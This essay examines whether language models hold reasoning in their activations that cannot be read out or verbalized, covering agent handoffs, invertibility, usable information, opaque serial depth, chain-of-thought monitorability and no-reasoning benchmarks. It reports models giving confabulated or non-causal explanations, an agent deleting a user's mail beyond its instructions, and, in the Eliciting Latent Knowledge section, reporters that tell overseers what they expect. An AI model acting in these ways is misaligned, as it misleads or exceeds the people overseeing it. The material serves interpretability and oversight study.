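# Whether language models hold reasoning in their activations that cannot be read out or put into words

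## The claim and what it means for activations to hold reasoning

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text through a lot of arithmetic. The intermediate results are long lists of numbers called activations, and only a small part of the information in them appears in the text. Interpretability researchers, who study how these models work internally, want to know how much of the rest is reasoning and whether anyone, including the model, can put it into words. The answer matters to people who supervise AI systems by reading their output. It also matters to people who build AI agents, programs that let a model work on a task for hours or days, because an agent has to leave notes for itself and loses whatever the notes omit.

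### Lee's argument

In *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”* (May 2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee described testing ChatGPT on an unpublished essay he wrote in 2012 about a theft of maple syrup in Canada. He pasted five paragraphs into ChatGPT in incognito mode, and it guessed that the author was Nate Silver or Matthew Yglesias. After four more paragraphs it named Lee, with some confidence. When Lee asked why, it could not give a reason, such as a recurring phrase, policy framing or article structure that tied the essay to him.

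People are often in the same position, as when they say that an idea is on the tip of their tongue or that they know something in their gut. Lee calls this implicit knowledge, which a person or model can act on but not fully explain, and he holds that models have a lot of it.

Other writers had also noticed that models can identify authors from their prose. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported, in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, that Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of an unpublished column, from a school progress report, and from a college application essay she had written fifteen years earlier. Claude's explanations were often nonsense. For a film review, it cited effective altruists' supposed fondness for the film. Piper concluded that the models pick up imperceptible tics of prose and then invent a chain of deductions to explain the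 identification. A blogger who repeated the experiment in *Claude knows who you are* (2026) also found that Claude reliably identified the writer from the prose while claiming not to know the writer.

These are anecdotes, but Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) have since measured the skill properly in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. They gave models one text at a time, with no web access and no list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviewers' identities never became public. Recognition depended on exposure in training, as Lee supposed. On Reddit, Fable 5.2 identified the author of 2% of comments from accounts with no other activity in the forum over the past year, and 69% of comments from accounts with more than 500 posts.

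Lee's example is out of date in one respect, because newer models can give reasons. The prompt required numbered observations with quotations, and the models supplied them. When a model with search access checked the verifiable claims in a sample of these explanations, it found outside support for 96%. But a reason can be true without affecting the model's answer. In the related task of telling human from machine writing, Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before language models existed. The researchers changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, and at most four verdicts changed, no more than when they reran the task without edits. The reason the model had cited therefore had almost no effect on its verdicts in those documents. Whether the reasons it gives for naming a particular person affect its answer is a separate question,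 which can't be settled by how plausible those reasons are.

From the author-recognition example Lee goes on to agents. Taken apart, the argument has five premises:

1. A language model has implicit knowledge, which it can use but cannot state in natural language, code or any other explicit form.
2. It acquires most or all of this knowledge in training. Developers then freeze its weights, the numbers that fix how it computes, and it picks up few new patterns from what it meets on the job.
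3. Long tasks outgrow the amount of text a model can take in at once, so an agent works in sessions and carries its state from one to the next in files.
4. Implicit knowledge does not fit in files, so whatever a session has built up of it ends with the session.
5. Original insights start out as implicit knowledge, in the form of hunches and half-formed theories.

Lee concludes that agents as currently designed cannot learn from an experiment as richly as a scientist does, and that people will have to do the deep thinking for at least the next few years. He takes the premise about files from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who described the new agents as a language model with a command line, a file system and a timer that wakes it up. Andreessen said approvingly that "your agent is just its files", so an owner can swap the model underneath and keep the agent. Lee compares this to an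 office that hires a different temp each week, with each one spending hours writing up the week's work for the next. He thinks that might work for a receptionist but not for his own job, because after more than twenty years of reporting he has hunches he could not write down for a successor. He grants that models read and write so fast that thousands of such cycles might make progress even on fairly hard problems.

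The premise that implicit knowledge does not fit in files is true by definition, since implicit knowledge is knowledge that no explicit form can hold, and no experiment could refute it. An experiment can test whether a working session produces any such knowledge and whether losing it does harm. Author recognition is poor evidence of either. ChatGPT learned Lee's style in training, so that knowledge is in the weights. Every later session starts from the same weights, so a handoff (the point where one session ends and another takes over from its notes) loses none of it. The premises are also in some tension, because a handoff can lose few new hunches if models form few of them while working.

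The argument therefore depends on sessions building something up, and an earlier essay gives a reason to think they do. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Patel (2025) argued that models lack continual learning, the ability to keep improving with practice as an employee does. But he noticed that they improve within a session. When he writes an essay with a model, its suggestions are bad for the first four paragraphs but start to be good after he rewrites a paragraph in the session. The model has lost this grasp of his taste by the end of the session. Patel expects a written summary to preserve it badly, and compares the method to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions. He later wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten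 years.

The idea that some knowledge can't be put into words is older than language models. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, called such knowledge tacit and held that people know more than they can tell. In the comments on Lee's essay at Understanding AI, one reader recalled that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a similar point against the expert systems of the 1980s, programs that ran on rules written down from specialists. Another reader objected that developers can always retrain a model on what its agents have accumulated. That is a fair reply to the premise about frozen weights if the training data include the raw records of the work, since a model retrained only on the notes would miss whatever they omit.

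### How a language model computes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds to it, so hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Δ, where hₗ is the residual stream after layer l and Δ is the next layer's contribution. Here, an activation means the vector at one layer and one token position.

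*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper that Anthropic's interpretability researchers published in July 2026, describes how the residual stream changes across the layers. At the first layer, the residual stream encodes little more than which token is at that position. At the last layer, the model multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores are the next-token prediction. One run through all the layers is a forward pass. To write text, the model picks a token according to the scores, appends it to the text and runs again.

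Layers also use information from earlier in the text. At each position, every layer computes two further vectors, a key and a value, and stores them in the KV cache. At later positions, the layer compares the current position with the stored keys and takes in the values from the positions that match best. The cache therefore carries information from one forward pass to the next, in addition to the token the model has just written. A result computed at one position remains available later even if the model wrote none of it down. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language companion to the paper, contrasts this with human working memory, which fades within seconds.

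The number of layers limits the depth of computation in a single forward pass. A model can get around this limit by writing out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each written step then becomes input to later passes.

An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with tools such as a command line and a file system. The model's context window is the text it can take in at one time. Lee puts its size at about a million tokens for leading models, and developers try to stay well below that because long contexts cost money and degrade performance. When the window fills up, the program deletes or summarises older material, which is called compaction. At a handoff, the next session starts from notes, files or a summary, without the old KV cache.

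The model's weights and the text determine the contents of the cache. If the cache is lost, a second copy of the model can read the same text and compute the same keys and values, apart from rounding errors. The activations of a session therefore contain no information about the task that the full text and the weights together lack. They contain work done on that information, which a successor can redo if it has the text, so the danger is losing the text. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) found that a fresh agent with the complete record of earlier attempts did as well as the agent that had made them.

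### Encoded, causally used, verbalizable, verbalized

Saying that a model "has" a thought can mean several things, which researchers test in different ways. An example in the Anthropic paper separates them. The model completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Something is encoded in an activation if some decoder can recover it from that activation, whether or not the model uses it. "Spider" is encoded in this sense. The researchers found it in the middle layers using their Jacobian lens, a method that lists the words an activation disposes the model to say, averaged over many contexts. Being encoded is a weak property. If a classifier could also recover from the same activation that the animal has venom, that would show nothing about how the model arrived at eight.

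Information is causally used if changing it inside the model changes what the model does. "Spider" also meets this definition, since the answer became "6" when the researchers replaced it with "ant". If someone erased the information about venom and the answer stayed "8", that information would be encoded but not used for this task.

Verbalizable content is held in a form that the model could put into words if asked, even if it is not about to do so. This is why the Jacobian lens averages over many contexts instead of looking only at the current sentence. If someone asks the model which animal it had in mind, a correct answer shows that it can produce the word "spider", but not that it used the earlier activation, because the prompt is still there and the model could have worked out the answer again.

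Finally, content is verbalized if it appears in the model's output, including the chain of thought. "Spider" was not verbalized because the model did not first write that the animal is a spider.

A model can also verbalize content that it hardly uses. Opus 5.5 cited the date in its verdicts but hardly used it for the documents that the researchers altered. Conversely, a model can use content that is not in verbalizable form at that moment. Claude breaks lines of text at about the right width, which requires a running count of characters, but no numbers appear in the Jacobian lens until a question calls for the count. The phrase "could say if asked" has to allow for this, because asking may itself put the content into a form that the model can verbalize.

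Oliver's Notes' *Represented vs. Expressed Knowledge* recommends treating "the model knows X" as shorthand for a claim about a particular readout. A benchmark may correctly show that the output lacks an answer while a probe, a small classifier trained on activations, correctly shows that some layer encodes it. This can happen because a later part of the network suppresses the answer, because the remaining layers never move it to where the output can draw on it, or because the form of the prompt favours some other wording. Researchers need an intervention to tell which of these happened.

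To hold "spider" is to hold a single fact about the prompt, but reasoning also requires steps from one piece of content to another, here from the web-spinning animal to the spider and from the spider to its legs. A model that had memorised the whole phrase together with its answer would also print "8", and its activations might still contain "spider" as a by-product. To show a step, researchers need evidence of dependence, meaning that the later content changes when the earlier content does. Finding the pieces of content in the right order also helps. When Claude Opus 4.5 works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 coming to the top at successively later layers.

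On this view, the maple-syrup essay may not be a case of hidden reasoning. ChatGPT might have gone from a very large number of faint cues to a name in one associative step, with no intermediate conclusions. If so, it had knowledge it could not express but no line of argument to report, and its failure to give reasons reflected what happened more accurately than a tidy list would have.

### Five meanings of "cannot be read out"

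The word "cannot" hides at least as much as the word "have". When someone claims that a model's reasoning cannot be read out or put into words, they may mean any of the following, where "say" covers everything the model writes:

1. The model did not say it.
2. The model could not say it if asked.
3. Present tools cannot read it.
4. No feasible tool could read it.
5. No text of practical length could state it.

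A model's failure to mention something is easy to establish but proves little, as the spider example shows. The claim that the model could not put it into words if asked is about the model's abilities, and one failed request is weak evidence for it, because another wording or a stronger model might succeed. That claim also doesn't cover what tools can read from the activations. A probe may recover information that the model fails to report, and existing probes may miss information that it does report.

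Claims that present tools cannot read some of a model's reasoning soon go out of date. The stronger claim that no feasible tool could read it needs a theoretical argument, because the failures of today's methods are not enough to establish it. This stronger claim is also hard to reconcile with the model using that reasoning, since any later layer that uses some content is itself a mechanism that can extract it. It might still be impossible to translate that content into something a person could follow.

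Reasoning might also take too many words to describe usefully, even if a tool could copy the activation exactly. For example, a model might recognise a writer from thousands of very weak cues. A full description of those cues would be possible in principle, but too long to be useful in a file of notes.

The word "tacit" has the same ambiguity in writing on human expertise. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing workplace knowledge through AI agents, uses Collins's division of tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds. In its account, an AI system's recorded memory can partly capture relational knowledge, which lies in individual practice and exchange, but not bodily skill or collectively held knowledge. Someone other than the expert may also be able to state what the expert knows. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes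 using language models to study experts' decisions and write out patterns that the experts have trouble articulating, as steps a novice can follow. An expert's failure to explain something therefore doesn't prove that it can't be put into words, and the same caution applies to a model.

Lee's argument needs more than reasoning that was merely left out of the notes, because better instructions to the note-writer would fix that. Some of the losses cited in this debate are only omissions of this kind. Lee describes a woman who asked her agent to suggest emails for deletion without deleting any. Compaction dropped the second part of the request, and the agent began deleting her mail. Patel complains that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reverses optimisations because the reason for them was left out of the summary. Both the request and the reason could have gone into the notes in a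 sentence or two.

If Lee's argument is about the agents people use today, it needs the claim that the model could not state the reasoning in its activations if asked, because the model writes its own notes. If the argument is about a lasting limit, it needs the much stronger claim that no text of practical length could convey that reasoning. Otherwise developers could run a tool at each handoff that reads the activations and writes the missing sentences. Lee leaves both possibilities open when he says that the remedy will take at least new agent frameworks and perhaps a new architecture. The two readings about tools matter to his argument mainly because they affect what the remedy would be. They matter more to people who want to know what a model is doing.

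Even the reading about length is too easy to satisfy if "state" means "describe", because notes can also include examples. Suppose an agent has learned to recognise a new author but cannot explain the style. It can put ten pages of that author's prose into a file for a successor with the same weights to read. Lee doubts that a model can learn new authors during a session, and he replied to readers at Understanding AI that the question is hard to test without a large stock of unpublished articles. But if a model can, the file passes on the knowledge without anyone having put it into words. A handoff therefore destroys something for good only if a session produced it, the model was using it, and no text of practical length, including raw excerpts from the record, would let a successor recover it.

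## What theory says can be lost between activations and text

### The bandwidth argument

People often argue that text loses most of a model's reasoning because a token can carry far less information than an activation. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, where one bit is enough to answer one yes-or-no question. A residual stream of 8,192 numbers, at 16 bits each, can hold 8,192 × 16 = 131,072 bits, about 7,900 times as much.

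The post *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* lists this loss as the first reason developers might move to "neuralese", in which a model reasons in long chains of vectors without writing text. It also gives the counterargument that tokens may divide up the space of vectors along the distinctions that matter, so the discarded detail would be superfluous. The post argues that this is doubtful, because it would be strange if tokens that represent human speech were the best language for a machine that can use such rich vectors.

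Both sides are guessing about how much of the vector matters, but the ratio overstates the loss either way because it compares capacities rather than the information actually present. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰ possible ten-token prompts, and with fixed weights each produces one activation at a given layer and position. The activation therefore carries at most 166 bits of information about the prompt, however many numbers the vector has. It may also reflect facts from training, such as how many legs a spider has, but every copy of the model has those facts in its weights. The text could contain more information than the vector can hold only if it runs past about 7,900 tokens.

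The ratio also leaves out the KV cache, through which later positions can read information from earlier ones without any token in between. The cache can't carry information back down the stack of layers, because each layer reads only what the layers below it produced. If a 60-layer model has computed a result by layer 40 at one position, layers 41 to 60 can use that result at every later position, but layers 1 to 40 cannot. However much text follows, at most 20 layers of further work can build on the result unless the model writes it down as a token, which makes it available from layer 1. The limit of 16.6 bits per step applies only to this path from late layers to early ones. One reader of *13 Arguments* commented that unread thinking can span a whole reasoning trace but has to remain shallow.

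### Recomputing activations from the transcript

A stronger objection to the bandwidth argument is that a second copy of the model can recompute the activations from the text. The activation at a given layer and position is a function of only the weights and the tokens so far. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, point out that this forward computation is deterministic and that chance enters only when the program draws the next token. The transcript records each draw. A model playing Hangman therefore cannot hold a secret word that the text and the weights do not already determine.

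Recomputing is also faster than the original work, because a successor that already has the tokens can process them in parallel instead of writing them one after another.

The objection holds only if the transcript is complete, including any chain of thought the user never saw and everything the agent's tools returned. The transcript must also fit in the successor's context window, and the successor must have the same weights. If any of these conditions fails, something is lost.

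If the successor gets a summary, most of the loss is between the text the agent read and the summary it wrote. Suppose an agent reads 200,000 tokens of error logs and leaves a 500-token note. The logs could contain up to 3.3 million bits, and the note at most 8,300. This gap would exist even if the agent could express everything in its activations in words, because it would still have to choose what to include in the note.

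A different model may lose something even with the whole transcript, because its weights compute different activations from the same text. It may miss a pattern that the first model recognised from its training. Andreessen's idea of swapping the model and keeping the files is therefore riskier than giving the same files to another copy of the first model. A human reader is even worse off, because people cannot run the weights in their heads or read a million tokens in the few minutes a model takes.

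### Activations that determine the prompt

The text determines the activations, and the reverse is nearly true. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token. The squared distance between the two activations is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, a strong kind of smoothness, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. They rule out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. Random initialization therefore avoids the zero-volume set with probability one, and training by gradient descent does not lead into it. They also compared the activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two alike in any model they tested.

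The theorem treats activations as exact real numbers. If an activation is instead stored as 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each, there are more possible prompts of 8,000 tokens than possible activations, so some prompts must share an activation (a collision), though most of those prompts would be gibberish. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no collisions when it rounded activations to 8 bits, but a modest number at 4 bits. The most similar prompts also became harder to tell apart as they got longer. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that transformers are not invertible in the strict mathematical sense, since an arbitrary vector need not lead back to the input that produced it. They are invertible only for inputs that are real text.

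To recover a prompt, Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, needs the activations at every position of a layer. It starts at the first position and tries candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed activation, then keeps that token and repeats the search at the next position. It recovered 100 out of 100 20-token prompts exactly from the small model GPT-2, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Recovery from the last activation alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work.

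The paper concludes that when a probe fails, it is not because the information is missing. This is true of information about the prompt, but it makes successful decoding harder to interpret. Suppose a model reads "37 × 48" and a powerful decoder, given one of the model's activations, outputs 1,776. The model may have done the multiplication, or the decoder may have recovered the two numbers and multiplied them itself. Since the activation determines the prompt, a strong enough decoder can derive anything that follows from the prompt, including conclusions the model never reached. A language model used as a decoder can also guess from context. If "encoded" means only that some decoder can produce the answer from the activation, then even an early layer encodes the solution to every problem in the prompt. The definition is informative only if it limits what the decoder may do.

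### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) measures the information that an observer with limited abilities can extract. Claude Shannon's information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. By Shannon's measure, an intercepted message in a breakable cipher reveals as much about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, even if no one can decrypt it in practice. Xu and colleagues instead choose a family V of predictors, such as all linear classifiers, and measure how much seeing the data improves the best prediction that family can make.

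In their notation, H_V(Y | X) is the smallest average error that any predictor in V achieves when it predicts Y from X, where the error is −log of the probability it gave to the true answer. H_V(Y) is the smallest average error without X. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V, the family of allowed predictors, contains every possible predictor, usable information equals Shannon information. With a smaller family, it can be much lower. Suppose an activation contains two independent numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and Y is whether they match. The numbers determine Y, so the Shannon information is one bit. But a linear classifier can only use a weighted sum of the numbers, and no weighted sum separates the matching pairs from the others, so its usable information is zero. A classifier that can multiply the two numbers gets the full bit. *Bridging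 Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a representation can have high total information and low usable information when it encodes a property in a very nonlinear form.

A property is hard to read out of an activation, for a given family of readers V, when the Shannon information about it is high but the information usable by V is close to zero. The different meanings of "cannot be read out" correspond to different families, and evidence about one family is little evidence about a larger one. If the claim is that present tools cannot read a property, V contains the probes and decoders that researchers have today. If the claim is that no feasible tool could, V contains every program that anyone could feasibly train and run. If the claim is that the model could not put the property into words, the relevant reader is the rest of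 the model, meaning its remaining layers and whatever it writes afterwards. A claim about text of practical length also restricts the channel, since the reader sees only a limited number of tokens of description.

Computation can increase usable information, but not Shannon information. Under the data processing inequality, processing a message cannot increase the Shannon information it contains about something else. But decrypting a message makes it more useful, and Xu and colleagues' measure of usable information rises accordingly. Similarly, the phrase "the animal that spins webs" already determines "spider", and a model's middle layers turn the phrase into a form from which a simple reader can get the word.

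The objection from recomputation has a weakness, which AlphaZero illustrates. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how this program reached superhuman play by practicing against itself, given only the rules of a game and no human games. Because the rules and the learning procedure are short to describe, classical information theory seems to imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues take this as a reason to measure information relative to an observer with limited computing power. The claim that a session's activations contain nothing beyond the text and the weights is true in the same narrow sense, since it ignores the computation needed to recover the work. Recreating AlphaZero means training it again. A model can recreate a session's activations in one parallel reading of the transcript, but a person with the same transcript may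 never be able to reconstruct the work.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Complexity theory can limit how much work a transformer does in its activations before some of it has to pass through text. The limit is defined using circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of gates in which each needs the output of the one before. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) showed that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, assuming that the precision of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Circuits can solve the problems in TC⁰ with a depth that stays constant as the input grows, if the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial and some gates may output the majority value of their inputs. Transformers fall in this class because they are designed to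 be highly parallel, which also makes them practical to train at large scale.

Following five cups through a long series of shuffles is a problem that probably lies outside TC⁰. Each shuffle acts on the result of the last, and no one knows a way to compress an arbitrarily long series into a fixed number of parallel rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a slightly idealised transformer gains if it can write intermediate steps first. For the case of very few steps, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) gives a tighter limit. Together the results are:

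| Written steps, for an input of length n | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can, including the shuffled cups |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that T written steps are enough to simulate any circuit with T gates. They also trained small transformers on four tasks. Adding numbers modulo a fixed number is easy to do in parallel, and one layer was enough for the simplest case. The other three tasks, composing permutations (the cups problem), repeated squaring and evaluating circuits, all seem to need serial work. Even shallow transformers succeeded at these three with written steps, but without them the transformers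 needed very many layers or failed altogether.

The steps help because of their content. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) considered a transformer that adds meaningless filler tokens before its answer. The filler gives the transformer more positions to compute at, and so more room in the KV cache, but a polynomial amount of it leaves the transformer within TC⁰. Widening the vectors doesn't take it beyond TC⁰ either, unless the width grows faster than any polynomial. Returning a few bits to the first layer can therefore let a transformer solve problems that it couldn't solve with any practical amount of extra room in the activations, which is the opposite of what the bandwidth ratio suggests.

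These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without bound, so they don't rule out a large model tracking cups through twenty shuffles in one pass. They also concern what some setting of the weights could do, and training may not find that setting. The gap between TC⁰ and polynomial time is a conjecture. Kolaitis and Sengupta list whether the two classes are the same as an open question.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes measuring actual models by their opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of operations a model can perform without passing through something readable, such as a written token. The paper counts only simple operations with at most two inputs, so adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps. It gives an upper bound of 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google.

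Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, refined the definition and gave an approximate formula for a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a text of S tokens:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

With 80 layers, 8,192 numbers and 131,072 tokens, this gives 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880 steps. Doubling the length of the text adds only 80 steps, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total. No open-source model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000.

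Their account of agents bears on Lee's argument. An agent may run for days, summarize its context, keep notes and exchange messages with other agents. As long as all of this happens in text, its opaque serial depth is no greater than that of a single forward pass. The depth would rise if the agent stored vectors as memories, if the model fed vectors back into itself, or if developers looped the layers, running them several times per token. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and they think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant cause.

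Opaque serial depth depends on a judgement about what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that a model that refines a whole passage at once has 28.6 times the depth of a comparable model if its intermediate states count as unreadable, and 1.1 times if they count as readable. Sheffield and colleagues count written tokens as readable if the model first learned them from human text, even if later training has garbled the chain of thought. A low depth therefore shows that long reasoning must pass through tokens, but not that a person could follow them.

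Despite its limited depth, a model can weigh thousands of faint cues at once and arrive at a name in a few dozen layers, as ChatGPT may have done with the maple-syrup essay. Theory makes it unlikely that an agent's activations hide a long argument, none of which appears in the text. But it readily allows hidden recognition and intuition, which are closer to the hunches Lee has in mind. Another copy of the model can form such a hunch again from the same text, because doing so takes only a forward pass.

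### Limits on reading in principle

No efficient tool can be guaranteed to read everything, because under standard cryptographic assumptions a program can hide content so well that the tool cannot distinguish it from noise without the key. Even when content is easy to extract, researchers may be unable to tell whether their tool is extracting it.

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions, and the system chooses actions whose forecast looks good. Suppose some actions would let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor may have to represent the theft to forecast the footage correctly, even though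 the diamond will appear to be still there in the footage.

To find out what information the predictor's activations hold, the developers train a second model, the reporter, which receives those activations and a question such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They train it on cases in which people are confident of the answer. Two different kinds of reporter would do equally well on those cases. A direct translator finds the predictor's own representation of the diamond and puts it into words. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that as its answer. The two disagree only when the footage would fool a person, and the developers have no correct answers for those cases.

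Training might even favour the simulator. If people sometimes mislabel a case, the simulator reproduces their mistake and scores better than the translator. Better-informed people could label the harder cases, but then the reporter can learn to simulate them instead. One could also penalise complicated reporters, but this would favour the simulator if the predictor's concepts are so unlike human ones that translating them is more complicated than imitating a person. Christiano, Cotra and Xu count a method as a failure if they can describe a plausible model that defeats it. No method in their report met this demanding standard, but they did not show that ordinary training produces human simulators.

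Measuring usable information doesn't solve this problem, because estimating it requires examples with known answers. Usable information about the predictor's knowledge of the theft can be high even when training selects the wrong reader. The human simulator is easier to build because the activations determine the input, so it can reconstruct the footage from them and ignore everything else the predictor has computed.

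This matters little for "spider", because researchers know the answer and can check the tool's output against it. Checking is harder when an agent has a half-formed idea about an experiment that no one yet understands. Nobody could supply the correct wording to train the tool on, and a tool trained on ordinary examples might produce the idea a scientist would expect instead of the one the agent has.

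## What models work out without writing anything down

The theorems about fixed depth give little indication of how much an existing model can work out before it writes. To measure that, researchers give the model a question with a short, checkable answer and tell it to reply with the answer alone. They turn off its reasoning mode where the provider allows this, and usually show it ten or twenty solved examples that go straight from question to answer. Where they can, they also begin the reply themselves with "Answer:", so that the next token has to be the answer.

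When a model has to answer without writing out any steps, intermediate results must stay in its activations and reach the answer through the layers and the KV cache. If the model is right more often than guessing or memorization can explain, it worked out the answer without writing the steps down. Several of the papers call this latent reasoning, although the test does not feed vectors back into the model.

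### Maths problems answered at once

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested models on 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from American middle-school and Hungarian high-school contests. He had first tried better-known collections, but Claude Opus 4.5 got 80% to 90% of those problems right without writing out any reasoning and did as well on hard problems as on easy ones, which strongly suggests that it had memorised the answers. On the new set, its accuracy fell steadily with difficulty, as expected if it was working the problems out.

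Opus 4.5 solved 45% of the new problems without writing out any reasoning. One was to count the ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The first tentacle can be paired with any of 7 others, the next free one with any of 5, and the next with any of 3, so the answer is 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105. Opus 4.5 got this right but failed to count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11. When the prompt stated each problem five times, it solved about half of those it estimated would take a strong high-school contestant three to four minutes. With 12,000 tokens for written reasoning, it solved 90.6% of the whole set.

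GPT-6 Astra has since closed most of that gap. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) tested it in September on almost the same problems. Astra solved 77% without written reasoning, compared with 39% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5, and nearly 90% when the problem was followed by meaningless text. It therefore does about as well without written reasoning as Opus 4.5 did with it nine months earlier.

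The same post estimates that Astra's time horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. The estimate is rough because Astra scored 98% or more on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and a curve fitted to success rates needs some failures to fix its position. The 31 short-answer benchmarks alone give 2.5 hours. The figure drops to 19 minutes after adding ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assuming Astra fails them all, or to 9 minutes after instead leaving out the benchmarks it has saturated. The post also cites a 30-minute estimate from the UK AI Security Institute, which used only maths.

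The skill also varies widely between tasks, which a single number doesn't show. Astra solved 55% of the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, where GPT-5.5 solved 1%, but only 31% of sudoku questions and 15% of KenKen, a similar puzzle with arithmetic. Across the benchmarks with enough data for separate estimates, the horizons ranged from 15 seconds to 2.6 hours. Human minutes are an awkward unit here because a model can do in parallel many things that a person does one after another.

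### Filler tokens and repeated questions

The meaningless text that helped Astra is called filler, and until recently it didn't help ordinary models. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that filler could work as well as a chain of thought on certain constructed tasks, but only for models trained to use it. The commercial models it discusses, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler than without.

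In Greenblatt's measurements, the change came with Claude 3 Opus. The table shows the share of his competition problems that models solved without writing out any reasoning. For the results in the right-hand column, the prompt contained the problem five times for the first four models, but only once for Astra, followed by the numbers from 1 to 500.

| Model and year of release | Problem stated once | With repeats or filler |
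|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 16.6% | 16.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 19.2% | 21.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 45.2% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 47.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 77.1% | 89.5% |

Filler could help because the model can use the extra positions for parallel work on the problem, although they add no depth.

A reader suggested that the improvement might come from the prompt making the model try harder, so Greenblatt tested this on Opus 4.5. The model scored 51% with filler, whether the prompt described the extra tokens as space to process the problem or as distractors. When the prompt mentioned filler but none was included, it scored 45.8%, about the same as with no filler at all. The tokens therefore have to be there, but their content hardly matters, since counting, rows of dots and lorem ipsum all worked about equally well.

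That pattern holds for Opus 4.5 on one set of problems. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tried 17 kinds of filler and found gains of up to 13 percentage points among 13 frontier models, but the best kind varied with the model, the task and the number of solved examples. Some kinds lowered scores. Lists of animals or fruits cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score from about 90% to near zero, because the model wrote at length instead of giving short answers.

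They also found a gain that extra computation can't explain. In one multiplication test with Qwen3-235B, they blocked the filler positions from reading anything earlier in the prompt. The model could not have used those positions to work on the question, yet the filler still helped, perhaps by changing how the model spreads its attention. But on other tasks, *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, moving the cached keys and values at the filler positions from one question to another also swapped the answers, so these positions must have held something specific to the question. Filler probably helps for more than one reason, and a higher score alone isn't enough to tell which one applies.

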